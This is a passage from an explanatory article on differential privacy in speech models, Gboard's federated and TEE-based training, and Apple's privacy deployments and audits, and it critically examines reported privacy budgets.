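A private speech classifier can appear fairly accurate even when it fails to distinguish between classes. Wen and colleagues trained classifiers on 20,000 Common Voice recordings labelled male, female or other. They chose these labels to test unbalanced data and don't recommend building systems that infer gender. At ε ≈ 0.12 per recording, the private model gave every test recording the same label. Its published scores imply that about 74% of the test recordings had that label, so its overall accuracy would have been about 74%.

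The researchers therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class. With three labels, a model that always chooses the same one scores 33.3%, however common that label is. At ε ≈ 0.5, the private model scored 39.6% and gave 93% of recordings the same label. In a simpler test with two classes, private models still collapsed at an ε of about 3.

The study combines several remedies:

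- Adjust each recording to a standard scale and length, so that gradients vary less.
- Give recordings from rare classes more weight in the loss.
- Let the private model use extra information such as metadata during training, but hide it half of the time so that the model also learns from the audio.
- Have the private model label 5,000 other recordings, train a new model on these labels together with the true ones, and release only the new model.

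The first two remedies were already in use when the private models collapsed at ε ≈ 0.12. The released models did slightly better, but still gave about 98% of recordings the same label, with a balanced accuracy of at most 36%. At ε ≈ 0.5 the improvement was larger, and balanced accuracy reached 44% to 46%. Some of the improvement probably came from the 5,000 true labels that the released models used without DP, since a model can't learn much from a private model that always gives the same answer. The study doesn't report the accuracy of a model trained on those 5,000 recordings alone.

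The small batches, of about 32 recordings, may also explain part of the collapse.

The stated values of ε may also be too low. The weight of each recording depends on how many recordings of its class are in the batch, so adding Alice's recording also changes the gradients of other people's recordings. The sum of the gradients can then change by more than the clipping limit, which violates an assumption of the privacy accounting. Fixed weights would avoid this.

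The guarantee doesn't cover whole speakers either. The researchers put no recording in both the private set and the set of 5,000, but a speaker could have recordings in both. That speaker's voice would then also have influenced the released model without protection.

### Small languages and unusual speech

Pelikan and colleagues suggest that 7 million users is realistic even for languages with relatively little data. Most languages have fewer than 7 million speakers, and only some of those speakers would take part. With 7 million users, ε would be about 42 at the lower noise level. For a smaller language, a developer would have to accept more errors, a weaker guarantee or both.

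The WER in that study is an average over all test recordings, so it doesn't show whether the noise reduced accuracy more for some speakers than for others. People with an uncommon accent or a speech disorder could lose more accuracy than the average suggests, as small groups did in the experiments on images and text. They are also among the people existing recognisers work worst for, so they have a lot to gain from training on recordings like theirs.

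Children's speech is a good example, because most recognisers learn mainly from adult speech. In the master's thesis *Privacy-Enhancing Federated Child Speech Recognition Using Machine Learning*, Lin (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on stories told by 377 children, 77 of whom had a developmental language disorder. Lin reports a word error rate of 21.3% with differential privacy at ε = 4.9, compared with 9.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

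The ε reported in the thesis is not reliable. The thesis calculates it for four rounds of training, apparently with 2,000 steps each, but the model with a WER of 21.3% trained for six rounds of 4,000. By a rough calculation, three times as many steps would raise ε to about 9. The guarantee also covers only a single audio sample, and the training set seems to have had about 14 samples per child.

Lin then lowered the WER to 11.1% by letting each clinic's copy of the model look up similar passages in the clinic's own training data. The thesis describes the guarantee as unchanged, but post-processing preserves the guarantee only if it doesn't use the private data again. Anyone who can see the improved transcripts may learn something about the stored recordings, and DP doesn't limit how much.

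One result is useful even without a valid ε. In the correct transcripts, children with the disorder used fewer words on average than other children (29 versus 35). One of the private models inserted words, mostly "and", and in its transcripts both groups averaged about 36. Another model, trained with more noise, preserved the difference. A clinic that relied on word counts from the first model could miss a sign of the disorder, and the overall WER would not show the problem.

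### Disguising the voice itself

Private training doesn't protect recordings that people send to the finished system, any more than it protects text prompts. It also can't prevent voice cloning, because current text-to-speech models can imitate a person from a short clip without having trained on that person's voice.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues instead use a form of local DP that disguises the voice before anyone shares the recording. Their system transcribes the speech, represents the voice as a list of 2,048 numbers, changes those numbers, and uses a text-to-speech model to turn the transcript into speech in the new voice.

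Adding noise to the voice is impractical. The noise has to hide the difference between any two possible voices, and the system allows them to be up to 37 units apart. In the version with noise of equal strength in all directions, its average length is

2,048 × 37 / ε

At ε = 1, the noise has a magnitude of about 76,000, while the list of numbers representing the voice has a magnitude of at most 18.5. The two only become similar in size at an ε of around 4,700. At an ε of about 2,500, voice-matching software did little better than chance on average. But when the compared recordings contained the same words, an attack using the same method still correctly matched 20% to 30% of recordings from the same speaker, while wrongly matching 1% of recordings from different speakers.

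A better method replaces the voice with one of 527 public donor voices, chosen at random but weighted toward voices that resemble the original. Each donor's probability is proportional to e^(εs/4), where s is its similarity to the original voice, from −1 to 1. At ε = 4, the most similar voice possible is only e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be chosen as the least similar one.

Voice-matching software did no better than chance at linking disguised recordings to their speakers at values of ε up to about 100. An ε of 100 is far too large to guarantee this against every attacker, but the operator has little reason to set it so high unless the new voice must resemble the old one. Speech quality hardly changed across the values of ε tested. At ε = 0, every donor voice is equally likely to be chosen, so the choice reveals nothing about the speaker.

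The privacy unit matters here too, because choosing a new donor for each recording uses more of the privacy budget every time someone speaks. Keeping one donor per person avoids this, but then anyone can tell which recordings come from the same person. The system also has to know who is speaking before it chooses a donor.

The voice-matching software in these tests had not trained on disguised speech, and attackers can do much better with software that has. *VoxGuard* tested a different method of disguising voices, which has no DP guarantee. With 200 recordings per person and software adapted to disguised speech, an attacker correctly matched 59% of recordings at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Simple classifiers also recovered gender and accent almost perfectly. A small ε is more reassuring against an attacker like this than a good test result at ε = 100.

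Even if a speaker's voice is perfectly disguised, their vocabulary, their phrasing and the facts they mention can still identify them. The language models that identified forum users from their posts could be just as useful for identifying speakers from transcripts.

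## Who uses it on real people's data, and can outsiders check?

The best-documented case is Gboard, Google's keyboard app for Android phones. Its language models suggest the next word and help choose between candidate words as people type. Google first tried federated learning for Gboard in 2017 and added formal DP guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024).

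By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty Gboard models with DP-FTRL, which adds noise that partly cancels out between steps. In each round, at least 6,500 phones train the current model on what their owners typed and send clipped changes to a server, which combines them and adds the noise. The models have 2.4 million to 6.4 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Google also made DP a condition for training and launching any future Gboard language model.

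The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes to one model. The table shows five of the models that suggest the next word. The author calculated the ε values using the simple conversion from zCDP.

| Model | Estimated phones | Wait between contributions | Rounds | zCDP | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Change in share of suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 48 hours | 530 | 1.86 | 14.9 | +3.99% |
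| German (Germany) | 3.24 million | 48 hours | 930 | 0.48 | 7.1 | +8.28% |
| English (US), first version | 13 million | 48 hours | 2,800 | 1.31 | 12.3 | −0.39% |
| English (US), second version | 15 million | 144 hours | 1,360 | 0.25 | 5.0 | −0.30% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 144 hours | 3,600 | 0.45 | 6.9 | +0.18% |

The large gains in Portugal and Germany are weak evidence of how much DP reduces a model's usefulness, because the new models there replaced much simpler ones based on short word sequences. In the US and Brazil, they replaced neural networks trained without DP, and people accepted suggestions about as often as before. Pretraining on public web text may have helped. In tests on the British English model, it reduced the private training needed by about 1,000 rounds.

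Portugal's model has the weakest guarantee because it has so few phones. A single phone could take part in up to eight of the 530 rounds. The training schedule also matters. The second American model had only slightly more phones than the first, but it trained for half as many rounds and each phone had to wait three times as long between contributions, which helped cut the zCDP budget to a fifth of the first model's.

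Each of these budgets covers only one model. A phone in Spain could contribute to both the next-word model (zCDP 0.35) and another that ranks candidate words (zCDP 0.89). Together the budgets add up to 1.24, or an ε of about 12, and retraining either model on the same phones would increase the total. Xu and colleagues also leave out the privacy loss from what they call a modest amount of tuning.

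### How the 2026 system works

Outsiders could check very little of this. With considerable effort, someone could reverse-engineer the software on their own phone, but they couldn't see what Google's server did, including whether it added the noise. For two of the models, Google used secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of many phones' changes, but it made training notably slower.

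Daly and colleagues announced a replacement on 2 October 2026. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are parts of a server that isolate a program from the server's owner and can prove to others which program is running. Training now goes as follows:

1. Google writes an access policy, which contains the full training program and digital fingerprints of the software allowed to run it, and publishes the policy in a public log.
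2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs inside TEEs. The phone checks that the service's software and the access policy are both in the log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the data to that policy and uploads it. Google stores the upload but can't read it.
4. When training starts, the key service releases the decryption keys only to TEEs running the software named in the policy.
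5. A main TEE runs the program, which trains the model with DP. It can hand parts of the work to other TEEs once it has checked their software.
6. The program releases the noisy model. Everything else that leaves the TEEs is encrypted.

The system also has to prevent Google from restarting the program at will. Otherwise, Google could collect many copies of the same update, each with fresh noise, and average the noise away. The key service therefore tracks what the program has already released. In an example from Daly and colleagues, a program publishes a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the encrypted records of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier round, because that would let it publish the round-200 model a second time.

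The new design changes what "federated" means, because phones now upload the training data itself, in encrypted form, instead of only changes to the model. In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Google researchers Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a definition that allows this, based on principles such as people's control over their data instead of where the computing happens. People can still opt out of contributing. The decryption keys also expire after a certain time, which makes the uploads unreadable, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis.

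### A smaller budget in less time

When Google trained a Japanese model on the old system over 38 days, 35.5 million phones were at some point charging and on Wi-Fi, but only 8.5 million contributed. About 20.5 million were never given work, and 6.5 million started but never finished. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of taking part, so the model learned more from some people than others.

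In the new system, a phone only has to prepare and upload its data. Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Both the old and new runs lasted 3,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions per round, or 19.5 million per run. On average, each phone contributed 2.3 times in the old run, but each upload was used only 1.1 times in the new one.

Having all the data in advance also makes it possible to schedule when each upload is used. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the old system could use the same phone up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds in between. The new one used each upload at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. As a result, it reached a zCDP of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54 for the same guarantee.

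Google then compared English models in a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best model from the new system had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. People typed equally fast with both and corrected the suggestions about as often. Training the new model took three weeks instead of two months.

By the author's arithmetic, the two budgets convert to an ε of about 4.7 and 8.3 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, or about 4.1 and 7.5 with the tighter conversion that Xu and colleagues used. Because the noise is Gaussian, the budgets also imply that an attacker who starts from even odds could correctly guess whether a phone took part at most 63% of the time with the new model and 71% with the old one. Both budgets are fairly strong for a guarantee that covers a whole phone.

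The test shows that the new system can give a stronger guarantee without making typing worse. It doesn't show that typing improves, although the paper's abstract also mentions better accuracy. Google tried only one configuration per model, so other configurations may do better.

### What people still have to trust

A TEE can prove which program ran, but not that the program is correct. Daly and colleagues leave it to the program's author to make sure that everything the program releases has enough noise. If the author makes a mistake in the privacy accounting, the TEE will still run the program. The public log makes it possible to check the published programs, but someone with the right expertise still has to read them.

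Google can also keep some of the code secret. It may load settings while the program is running and use a private method to process each person's data before training. An auditor has to establish from the public program that neither the settings nor the method can weaken the guarantee.

The hardware is another weak point. Someone who controls the server may be able to learn about the data through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of memory it uses. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. People also have to trust AMD and Intel, whose chips the system uses. If a design flaw let an attacker forge the chip's proof, the key service could release the keys to a program running outside a TEE.

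Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. The experiments ran on as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models may need graphics processors (GPUs) inside the TEEs and faster communication between machines.

### Checking training on ordinary GPUs

Most existing GPUs either can't run as trusted execution environments (TEEs) or do so slowly. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) therefore use an ordinary GPU to compute, clip and add up the gradients. A TEE on the main processor adds the noise, updates the model and recomputes randomly chosen steps to check the GPU's results.

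Ge and colleagues assume that the company training the model may want to cheat, since less noise gives a better model. The random checks make frequent cheating risky. If the TEE rechecked 5% of the steps, a company that cheated in 50 of them would have a 92% chance of being caught. Rarer cheating could go unnoticed, but in the attacks the researchers tried, tampering with fewer than 50 steps improved the model little or not at all and caused no measurable extra leakage. They don't claim to have tested every possible attack.

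Their method made private training of language models 4.4% to 14.9% slower. Running all of the training inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor took 8 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary private training. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove that it followed the procedure without revealing the data, can take more than 1,000 times as long even for a model with 10 million parameters.

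The TEE also has to allow small differences, because GPUs and main processors round numbers differently. A dishonest company could hide small changes within that margin, so the system adds up the differences it finds and limits the total.

### Apple's training on people's devices

Apple has trained at least one model on its users' private data with DP. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that picks an app when someone asks the phone's assistant to do something, such as play music, without naming an app. Each device trains the model on its owner's past choices, adds noise to the result, encrypts it and sends it to a server.

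Before using real devices, the researchers simulated the training on about 788,000 examples that Apple already held. They set ε to 2 and δ to 10⁻⁶, with an average of one example per user. With 10,000 simulated devices in each round, the model chose the right app 85.2% of the time, compared with 85.6% after ordinary training. With 1,000 devices per round, accuracy fell to 83%.

Apple then trained the model on real devices and tested it for two weeks on about 15 million of them. The assistant had to ask people which app they meant 15.6% less often, and the share of tasks it completed rose by 0.07%. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to newer data, because people's habits had changed since Apple trained the old model.

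The ε of 2 applies only to the simulations. The paper gives no budget for the live training, so nobody outside Apple can tell from it how well the training protected those devices' owners. Gboard's published budgets are much more informative.

### Counting what people do

Many other deployments use DP to collect statistics about how people use a product. Apple describes two examples in *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy*. Both involve only people who have agreed to share analytics.

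Apple uses differential privacy for Genmoji, a feature that draws an emoji from a description such as "dinosaur in a cowboy hat". Apple asks randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular phrase, and each device sometimes gives a random answer, as in the tax survey. Hundreds of people must use the same phrase before Apple can discover it.

One of Apple's uses of differential privacy comes close to training on private email. Apple uses a language model to write many artificial messages and sends numerical summaries of them to participating devices. Each device works out which artificial message most resembles a few of its owner's recent emails, then reports its choice with noise added. Apple learns which messages were chosen most often overall and can use them to write more messages or to train a model. Training on these messages needs no further privacy budget because it is post-processing.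 The protection depends on the privacy budget for the reports, which Apple doesn't state in its description.

Apple's main protection for users' private data is to leave it out of foundation-model training. In its summary of training datasets, Apple (2026) states that it doesn't train these models on users' private data or their interactions with its products. It repeated this when it announced its third generation of models, which it built with Google.

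Google collects similar statistics, and has moved some of this work into TEEs:

- **New words.** Sun and Sun (2024), in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics*, describe how Gboard uses DP to find words missing from its dictionary. In Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, the computation runs in TEEs with published source code.
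- **Uses of AI features.** Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, apply the same approach to AI features on phones. According to conference slides published by USENIX, a language model inside a TEE reads transcripts and labels their topics. An analyst sees only noisy counts of common labels. "Business meeting" might appear, while a lone "alien encounter" would not. Finding the labels has a user-level ε of 1.
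- **Safety features.** Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, combine TEEs with a new form of secure aggregation to measure how well Android's on-device safety tools work.

Counting labels takes far less information from each person than training a language model does, so a small ε is much easier to achieve for the count. An ε of 1 for usage statistics is therefore not evidence that a company could train a useful chatbot at the same ε.

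### What outsiders found in Apple's software

Apple's analytics software adds noise on the device itself, so outsiders can reverse-engineer it. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) analyzed the software soon after Apple began using DP. It concluded that the privacy loss was higher than theorists usually consider acceptable, and that the total loss for one device might have no limit.

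In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran the software on two versions of macOS and compared its output with the advertised guarantees. Five of the nine mechanisms they tested violated those guarantees. These five accounted for 87% of data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in the newer Sequoia.

Some of the violations occurred because computers store fractions with limited precision, so certain noisy results can arise from one true answer but not another. Anyone who sees such a result can rule out the other answer, which DP with δ = 0 never allows. Every mechanism that relied on this kind of noise failed to meet its guarantee. Exploiting the flaw might take some skill, so a failed guarantee doesn't mean everyone's data was easy to read.

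In some settings, Apple had switched off the noise on the device and relied on secure aggregation to hide individual records, so anyone who obtained the device's logs before aggregation could read them. Chourasia and colleagues found leaked iPhone logs online and decoded private information from them, including websites visited in Safari and emoji typed on the keyboard.

The audit covered analytics, not the training system that Ji and colleagues describe. It is still a warning about private training, because it found errors in software that a large company had run for years. Statistical audits can miss such errors if they aren't large enough. Developers can catch some of them earlier with tools like the one in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), which adds privacy checks on neighbouring datasets to a program's ordinary tests.

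### Chatbots

None of these deployments trains a general-purpose chatbot on its users' conversations. The documents describing them don't state whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta uses DP for that purpose, or what each company does instead. Google requires DP for models in Gboard, its keyboard app, but that isn't evidence about how it trains Gemini.

Daly and colleagues note that Google, Apple and Meta use trusted execution environments or similar systems to answer some requests from phones. These systems are meant to keep a prompt private while a model on the company's servers processes it, which is a different protection from differential privacy.

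People who want to know how a chatbot company treats their conversations need a specific statement about training. Removing account names or filtering out personal details isn't DP. An opt-out is simpler than DP, and if the company honours it, the model never trains on the person's own messages, which protects those messages more strongly than any ε above zero. The opt-out doesn't cover what other people type about that person.

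If a company did state an ε for its chatbot, users would also need a reason to believe it. A system like Gboard's could provide much of the evidence, but it would first have to work for models far larger than 10 million parameters.
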